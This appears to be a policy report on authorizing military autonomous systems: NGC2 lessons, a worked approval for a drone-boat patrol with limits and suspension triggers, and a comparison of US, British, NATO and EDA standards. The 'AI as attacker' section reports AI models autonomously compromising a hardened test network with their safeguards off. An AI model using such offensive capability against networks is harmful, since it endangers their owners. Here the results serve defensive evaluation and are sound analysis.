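NGC2 supports the case for fast prototyping more than critics tend to admit. An official examined a working system seven weeks after the contract, when only one division had it, and much of the repair took days or weeks. Under the older process, reviewers might have found the same mistakes years later, when half the Army already had the equipment. Soldiers also found problems that a security review would have missed. An early version of the tablet software made them type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, which would have tempted units to leave their tablets unlocked.

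It gives much weaker support to the idea that a fast-moving programme needs no independent check. In its rapid exercises, the programme successfully demonstrated a prototype in live fire that its authorizing official considered very high risk. No gunner could have noticed the problem. Chiulli found it because his job did not depend on the demonstration. The public learned of it only through a leak, and still has to take the word of the Army and its contractors that the repairs work.

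Declaring the system ready in July was defensible for a gradual rollout to units that keep a backup, but it was too early to conclude that the network would hold up against a capable enemy. Publishing the DDIL and vulnerability test results, even in summary, would do more to settle that question than another exercise.

### AI as attacker

An approval rests partly on an estimate of what attackers can do, and AI has made such estimates go out of date much faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to measure how well AI models can break into them. In April 2026, a model completed an attack on AISI's small, weakly defended network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two models had taken over a hardened network, Zero Energy, in every completed run without human help. The network's designers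 had not deliberately left a way in, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which implies, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 percent in that setting (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

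The test conditions helped the attacker, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A company with an alert security team would be harder to attack, and an ordinary customer of the public model would face its safeguards. These differences offer a navy little reassurance, because a hostile state may have a model without safeguards, and capturing a boat would give that state a head start too. However, a model cannot attack a network it cannot reach, and a boat on a narrow radio link offers far fewer ways in than an office full of computers.

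Britain's cyber security agency responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The evidence behind a three-year ATO can therefore become outdated before the ATO ends, even if the system does not change. Evidence that four human specialists could not break into a boat in spring 2026 would have lost much of its value by December.

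The patrol's owners can use the same tools. At AISI's median cost of $168 a run, testing each monthly release with ten attempts would cost under $2,000 in computing, a small fraction of the price of a human team. The owners should not send a release to sea if any attempt on it succeeds.

### AI as reviewer

The Army has started to use AI for approvals. Chiulli, who became its acting chief information officer, leads Project Gatekeeper, which was due to begin on October 23, 2026. A company submits its code to an isolated environment, AI tools scan it, and the company gets "the green check mark" within minutes. Officials quoted in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) say they aim to make approval more accessible without lowering the security requirements. They also call the ATO a barrier, because some Army offices would not talk to a company without one.

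Gatekeeper would help with two of the four problems in Chiulli's own memo, the unassessed applications and the flaws in their code. It would do much less about the other two, because a scan of one company's code cannot show whether the Army has given every user access to everything or whether logging is switched on. Those faults arise when people assemble and configure a system, so the official still has to examine the assembled network.

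Mathematical proof offers stronger evidence than testing for some parts of the software, because it can cover every input of a given kind rather than only the inputs tried. A small program can check each step of the proof. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described work with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. One kind of proof shows that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

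The program that reads incoming radio messages on the patrol's boats is a good candidate for formal proof. It is small, it handles data that an enemy may have written, and a memory error in it could let the enemy take over the boat before any signature check runs. Engineers could have AI prove that no message of up to 10,000 bytes causes such an error, then have the pipeline recheck the proof automatically for each release.

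A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs take less work, the hard part becomes describing the system and its requirements correctly. NGC2's software could have been free of memory errors and still have shown secret data to every user. Engineers could also prove that no user can open a record above their clearance, but they would first have to state that rule and model the whole system that enforces it. Nobody can yet write such a rule for recognizing a fishing boat, so proofs will not replace trials of the recognition model.

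### A decision for the patrol

An official can decide by asking, for each gap in the evidence, whether a limit would contain the harm. If the evidence covers the planned use, the official approves. If there is a gap but an enforceable limit covers it, the official approves with that limit. The official should withhold approval when a failure could spread to other units or stay hidden and no limit would prevent that. Suppose the patrol's tests gave these results:

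| Part | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from the station | Specialists and AI tools, each starting with a captured boat, could not forge one | Approve |
| Video by satellite | Works with 15 craft; nobody has tried all 26 | Limit: the software lets at most 15 send video at once |
| Searching without contact | Fallbacks worked under jamming, but a combined attack scattered the boats in two trials out of ten | Limit: two hours without contact instead of six, and only within reach of a crewed ship |
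| Recognition model | Good results on stored pictures, few live runs | Limit: a person confirms each ship before a boat follows it |
| Connection to the ally's network | No log of who reads or changes the shared tracks | Withhold until the log works |

The patrol can sail under these limits and start watching the strait while the one part that could harm an ally stays disconnected. The approval should last about 90 days, long enough for three recognition models, and then lapse unless the official renews it. Software should enforce the limits wherever possible, because commanders could ignore a sentence in an approval letter as easily as they bypassed the age warnings before the strike on the school in Minab.

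The approval an update needs should depend on what the update can break. A new display for the shore station can go through the pipeline automatically. A new recognition model also needs the release officer's signature and a week on two boats before the rest receive it. In those 14 boat-days, a fault that appears on one day in five has about a 96 percent chance of showing up, but a fault that appears on one day in a hundred has only a 13 percent chance. New radio software or fallback rules need fresh trials and the authorizing official's own signature.

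The approval should also list in advance what will suspend it:

| Trigger | What stops | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| A boat obeys an order that the station did not send | The whole patrol, which comes home | New keys, a known cause and a failed attempt to repeat the forgery |
| A boat is captured or missing | That boat's credentials | Inspection ashore and new keys |
| Two boats make the same dangerous error within a week | The software version they share | A test that reproduces the error, and a repair that passes it |
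| Software reaches a boat without passing every check | That boat, and all automatic releases | A person's review of how it happened |
| Logs have a gap that jamming does not explain | Automatic releases | Two weeks of complete logs |
| Outside tests show that attackers can beat similar defences | Connections to shared networks, after 14 days | A new attack trial on the patrol |

The watch officer should be able to suspend the patrol immediately, but only the authorizing official should be able to allow it to resume. Otherwise the person under the most pressure to keep the boats at sea would decide whether they were safe.

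Most of these triggers stop only part of the patrol, because an enemy who learns the list may try to set them off and because some alarms will be false. If monitoring software wrongly flags each craft once in 1,000 days, 26 craft will produce a false alarm about every 38 days. Stopping the whole patrol for two days each time would leave the strait unwatched about 5 percent of the time, whereas stopping one boat would have little effect.

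The navy also needs a way to replace the patrol during a suspension. Units that receive NGC2's first layers hand in their old network equipment, which saves money and training but leaves them with less equipment to fall back on if the Army later finds a serious flaw. The navy should keep some crewed boats available for the strait at least until the patrol has passed its first few renewals. Without them, a commander facing a suspension would have strong reason to ask the Barrier Removal Board for a waiver.

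## Proposed standards and what each would require

One official set the limits in the patrol's approval by judgement, and another could have set quite different limits for the same boats. A common standard would narrow that difference by stating what evidence a system needs and who has to check it.

In the United States, the most detailed text of this kind is the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). Congress put three sections on AI security into the defence act for fiscal 2026 and is now finishing the act for fiscal 2027. A discussion draft by Senator Dave McCormick, the U.S. Senate's *Unmanned System Command and Control Integration Assessment Act of 2026* (2026), covers the software that controls uncrewed vehicles. Britain has a directive called JSP 936, NATO has a set of principles, and the European Defence Agency (EDA),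 which helps EU countries develop military equipment together, has published a white paper. Their legal force varies widely:

| Text | Legal force | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 guide | Advice, within binding rules on authorization | Nobody by itself | A security assessor, then the authorizing official |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1512 | Law | The Pentagon | Congress, through a report |
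| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1513 | Law, but contractors need a further rule | The Pentagon now, contractors later | Unsettled |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1533 | Law | The Pentagon | A new team inside the Pentagon |
| Fiscal 2027 act, section on drone boats | Bill | The Navy, if it passes | The Navy |
| Senate discussion draft | None | The Pentagon, if it passes | Attack testers certified by the NSA |
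| JSP 936 | Ministry directive | The British defence ministry | Senior officers in the ministry |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Members, by their own promise | Each member |
| EDA white paper | Advice | Nobody | Nobody |

### How much of this is binding

The July 2025 guide lets system owners choose which of its measures are appropriate and feasible. It does not apply retroactively to systems in operation, although owners should use it in their yearly security reviews. The guide cannot waive the requirement that an official authorise every system.

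The fiscal 2026 act became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to put a department-wide AI security policy into effect (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). Congress also wanted a report on existing practices and their gaps by August 31. Three weeks before that deadline, the report was still outstanding, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Whether the Pentagon met either date is unconfirmed.

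Section 1513 matters more to a company that builds boats, because it orders the Pentagon to write an AI security framework and impose it on contractors. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) sets a deadline for a progress update but not for the framework. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the framework is to be added to the Pentagon's procurement rules and to its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the programme that checks contractors' security. The second phase of CMMC was meant to rely more on outside assessors, but the Pentagon now lists a memo titled "Implementing Suspension of CMMC Phase II" among its new policies. If the suspension lasts, contractors may largely assess themselves against the AI rules too.

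The fiscal 2027 act was not yet law in early December. The House passed its version in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on December 8. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a version that day, so the details could still change.

### Evidence about models and data

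The guide requires an authorization to operate for the computers that host a model, but treats the model itself as a component that doesn't need its own. The model's developers assess it and add their assessment to the host system's file, including where the model came from, how they trained it, and the results of security scans and tests. If a scan finds a serious flaw that the developers can't repair, the authorizing official must either refuse authorization or document why the risk is acceptable.

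A new model usually needs no new authorization unless it changes the system's risk, so the patrol's June model could go aboard under the existing approval, with new evidence added to the file. The guide also suggests measures such as provenance records, integrity checks and a rule that two people approve each change. These would cover much of what the patrol needs to protect against tampering.

The guide sets no threshold for how much security evidence is enough, saying there is "no one-size-fits-all answer." It also leaves a model's performance to other offices, so the patrol's model could satisfy every security measure and still mistake fishing boats for missile boats.

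Section 1513 covers the threats of data poisoning, tampering, theft and insiders. It applies to a model's code, its training data and the software used to evaluate it. It gives priority to the most capable AI systems, so a boat's small recognition model could rank low. But it also makes the rules stricter where theft or tampering would cause more harm, which is a good argument for giving the model higher priority if the patrol depends on it.

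Section 1533 could eventually provide the missing pass mark. It required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop one framework for assessing AI models across the department, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2027 as the framework's due date. The patrol would load about six more monthly model updates before then.

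None of these sections ensures that one unit learns from another's failure. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, proposed a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes the programme as combining these reports with protected disclosure, which should make it easier for contractors to admit flaws. The same draft proposed a framework for deploying models rapidly, which would work well with the reporting programme because faster releases leave more flaws to find in use.

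### Evidence about links, positions and commands

Most of these texts treat an autonomous system as a computer that somebody might hack. The guide's list of threats to systems in use includes denial of service and floods of junk data, but not radio jamming or false satellite signals. The guide does call for testing in realistic contested environments. It also lets an official accept periods without monitoring if the reason is documented, an exception the jammed patrol would need.

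The closest thing to a lost-link standard is in the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill. *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster* (Williams, 2026) describes a House draft that would make the Navy certify the drone boats it buys. As quoted in NDTA's *House Lawmakers Want the Navy to Deploy Drone Boats Faster*, the boats must be able to function when communications are "denied, degraded, intermittent, or limited" and when positioning, navigation and timing are "degraded or unavailable". The December text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on the same subject.

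The quoted wording leaves two loopholes. A receiver that accepts a false signal still reports a position, so the Navy could argue that positioning was available and skip any test of spoofing. The word "function" is also so loose that a boat that returns home when jammed could count as functioning, even though it has abandoned its mission. The Navy would also be certifying boats that it is under pressure to buy.

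Several other sections of the December text could help with testing, judging by their titles. They cover protecting weapons against cyber attack, a repository for test data, regional test hubs and the availability of DOT&E's annual reports.

The proposal most relevant to forged commands was a pilot programme in the House bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It would have tested technology to authenticate "human authorization for consequential actions" and show who gave it. The research title of the December text has no section by that name, although the negotiators may have moved it elsewhere.

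McCormick's discussion draft covers jamming, loss of GPS and cyber attack, but mainly as subjects for study. The Pentagon would examine how well existing control systems withstand them, starting with Ukraine's Delta and an Israeli system for managing many drones at once. An independent panel of 10 to 15 people would review the work. If the Pentagon then recommended a control system, that system and anything built on the recommendation would need parts that can be replaced without a full redesign, and a red team certified by the NSA would have to attack them at least every two years. The draft sets no level of jamming that a system must survive.

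The draft's timing and scope also need fixing. The Pentagon would have 180 days both to begin the assessment and to deliver an interim report, so it could legally begin the assessment on the day the report was due. The draft's title covers all uncrewed systems, but its definition of a control framework mentions only aircraft. Read literally, the security rules would cover the patrol's six drones but not its twenty boats. The patrol would also go through 24 recognition models between one red-team test and the next.

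### Britain, NATO and the European Defence Agency

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It is an internal directive, so it binds the ministry's own organisations and reaches suppliers mainly through their contracts. Each major organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess a system's ethical risks and gather evidence throughout its life, from the first requirements to use in the field. The riskiest proposals go to more senior leaders for approval.

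JSP 936 is broader than the American guide because it covers safety, reliability and users' understanding of the system as well as security. Under it, a British version of the patrol would have a named officer answerable for the recognition model's mistakes. But JSP 936 sets no general failure rate or jamming test, and the officer would work for the organisation that wants the boats.

NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021 and revised their AI strategy in July 2024. The reliability principle calls for testing throughout a system's life. The governability principle includes the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A boat that is out of contact can meet that principle only if it carries its own monitor, a requirement the principle doesn't state. A NATO review board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in 2023.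 Even when finished, the standard would bind only the countries that chose to require it, as with NATO's message and label formats.

The European Defence Agency's (EDA) May 2025 white paper on trustworthy military AI encourages European countries to develop common terms and assessment methods, but the agency can't impose them. The EU's AI Act doesn't impose them either, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Before writing the British, NATO or EDA texts into a contract, buyers should check for later editions.

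### The proposals applied to the patrol

In the table below, "specific" means a text names the failure, or something very close to it, and calls for action. "General" means a broad duty could cover the failure.

| Failure | 2025 guide | Fiscal 2026 act | Drone-boat section | Senate draft | JSP 936 | NATO and EDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost links | General | None | Specific | Study only | General | General |
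| Forged commands | Specific | General | None | General | General | General |
| Poisoned data | Specific | Specific | None | General | General | General |
| Stale target data | None | None | None | None | General | General |
| Monthly model changes | Specific | General | None | General | General | General |
| An ally's data | General | None | None | General | General | General |

The British, NATO and European texts are rated "general" in every row because they set out broad duties. A patrol commander could cite these duties against almost any failure, but they are not specific enough for an engineer to decide whether a boat meets them.

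Nobody has proposed a specific rule for stale target data. The American texts protect the data used to build a model, but a system receives its target list later, from an intelligence office. A rule written only for AI systems might also not cover the old database behind the Minab strike. Yet a standard for stale target data would be one of the easiest to write, because it needs little more than an age limit for each kind of target and a rule on waivers.

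Assurance of an ally's data has a similar gap. The guide calls for an agreement whenever two systems connect, and the Senate draft would add data labels and gateways between classification levels. Those measures control who receives a report, but the patrol cannot learn from them whether the ally's drone had a working camera, or whether three reports came from one photograph. A useful standard would require the safeguards against lost details and double counting, and would give the receiving country some evidence of how the sender tests its sensors.

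The proposed standards only partly cover false positions, for the reason given above. None of them sets a test for several attacks at once, although a combined attack scattered the patrol's boats in its own trials.

### The argument over standardising early

A standard can lock in a design just before a better one appears. If a government had required every attack drone to carry a jam-resistant radio in 2023, it would have ruled out fibre-optic drones, which are controlled through a cable instead. McCormick's draft describes drone tactics in Ukraine as changing within weeks, far faster than most committees can rewrite a rule.

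The usual reply is to require a result and leave the method open. A rule that the operator must keep control with a 10-watt jammer five kilometres from the drone would allow fibre, a better antenna or a relay. Congress has considered both performance rules like this and rules that restrict design. The War Zone's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law* describes a draft of the fiscal 2026 act that could have excluded drone ships with room for a crew. Another provision in the same draft would have required contracts for medium and large drone ships to include a demonstration of at least 720 continuous hours.

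A performance rule still needs the right number. If breakdowns happen at random and a ship averages *M* hours between them, its chance of completing 720 hours without one is

e^(−720/*M*).

That chance is 5 percent when *M* is about 240 hours. A demonstration without a breakdown would therefore give the Navy 95 percent confidence that the ship averages more than ten days between breakdowns, which is poor for a vessel meant to spend months at sea. It also wouldn't test how the ship handles jamming unless the 720 hours included jamming.

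Some things do have to be identical, such as the format two boats use to exchange reports. The fiscal 2027 bill seems to have moved towards this narrower kind of standard. The House version had a section on a "common operating system" for small drones, and the nearest section in the December text is about an "interoperability framework". If the contents match the titles, companies could keep their own software as long as it worked with everyone else's.

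The second objection is that standards favour large suppliers. Suppose the evidence required for a boat costs $600,000 to produce, however many boats the company sells. A company selling 300 boats would have to add $2,000 to the price of each, while a company selling ten would have to add $60,000. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *A Decisive Shift*, Scott Sanders of Forterra, which makes self-driving military vehicles, said that having to prove trust raises cost, time and complexity, "but it creates a moat". The moat protects companies that have already paid for the testing, and Forterra presumably expects to be one of them.

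Common tests can also help small companies. If four military buyers would otherwise each demand their own $600,000 review, a single review that all four accept would cut the cost to the company selling ten boats from $2.4 million to $600,000. But any mistake in a shared review would affect all four buyers. A government that wants small suppliers could pay for the first test or lend them a range and a jammer. Maxime Gariel of Joby Aviation, another company in the article, said that the work slows early development but produces a more secure system over time, though neither he nor Sanders gave figures.

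Recent evidence strongly supports the third objection, that standards age quickly. The Pentagon issued its AI guide on July 14, 2025, to supplement its existing framework for managing security risk. On September 24, 72 days later, the Department of War (2025) announced a new framework. Much of the guide's advice is still sound, but readers now have to work out how it fits the new framework.

McCormick's draft refers to the latest version of a general NIST security framework, so that Congress need not amend the law each time the framework changes. It also calls for a review of the security standards at least every 18 months. That interval is reasonable for rules on access and repairs, but far too slow to keep up with jammers. A better arrangement would put lasting requirements, such as keeping control under jamming, in the standard and put the jammer's power and methods in a classified annex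 that testers update every few months.

Section 1513 already requires the Pentagon to weigh any slowdown in AI development against the security benefit. This gives officials a legal reason to keep the rules narrow and a reason to prefer shared tests, which take less time than separate ones.

The case for early standards is therefore strongest for message formats, evidence records and limits on the age of data, which are easy to adopt and don't require changes to the machine's design. Performance requirements for links and navigation are also worth setting early, but they need far more checking. An inspector can confirm in an hour that a radio changes frequency. It takes dozens of trials without a failure to show that a patrol rarely fails under even one kind of jamming, and the Pentagon has been cutting the staff who would oversee those trials.
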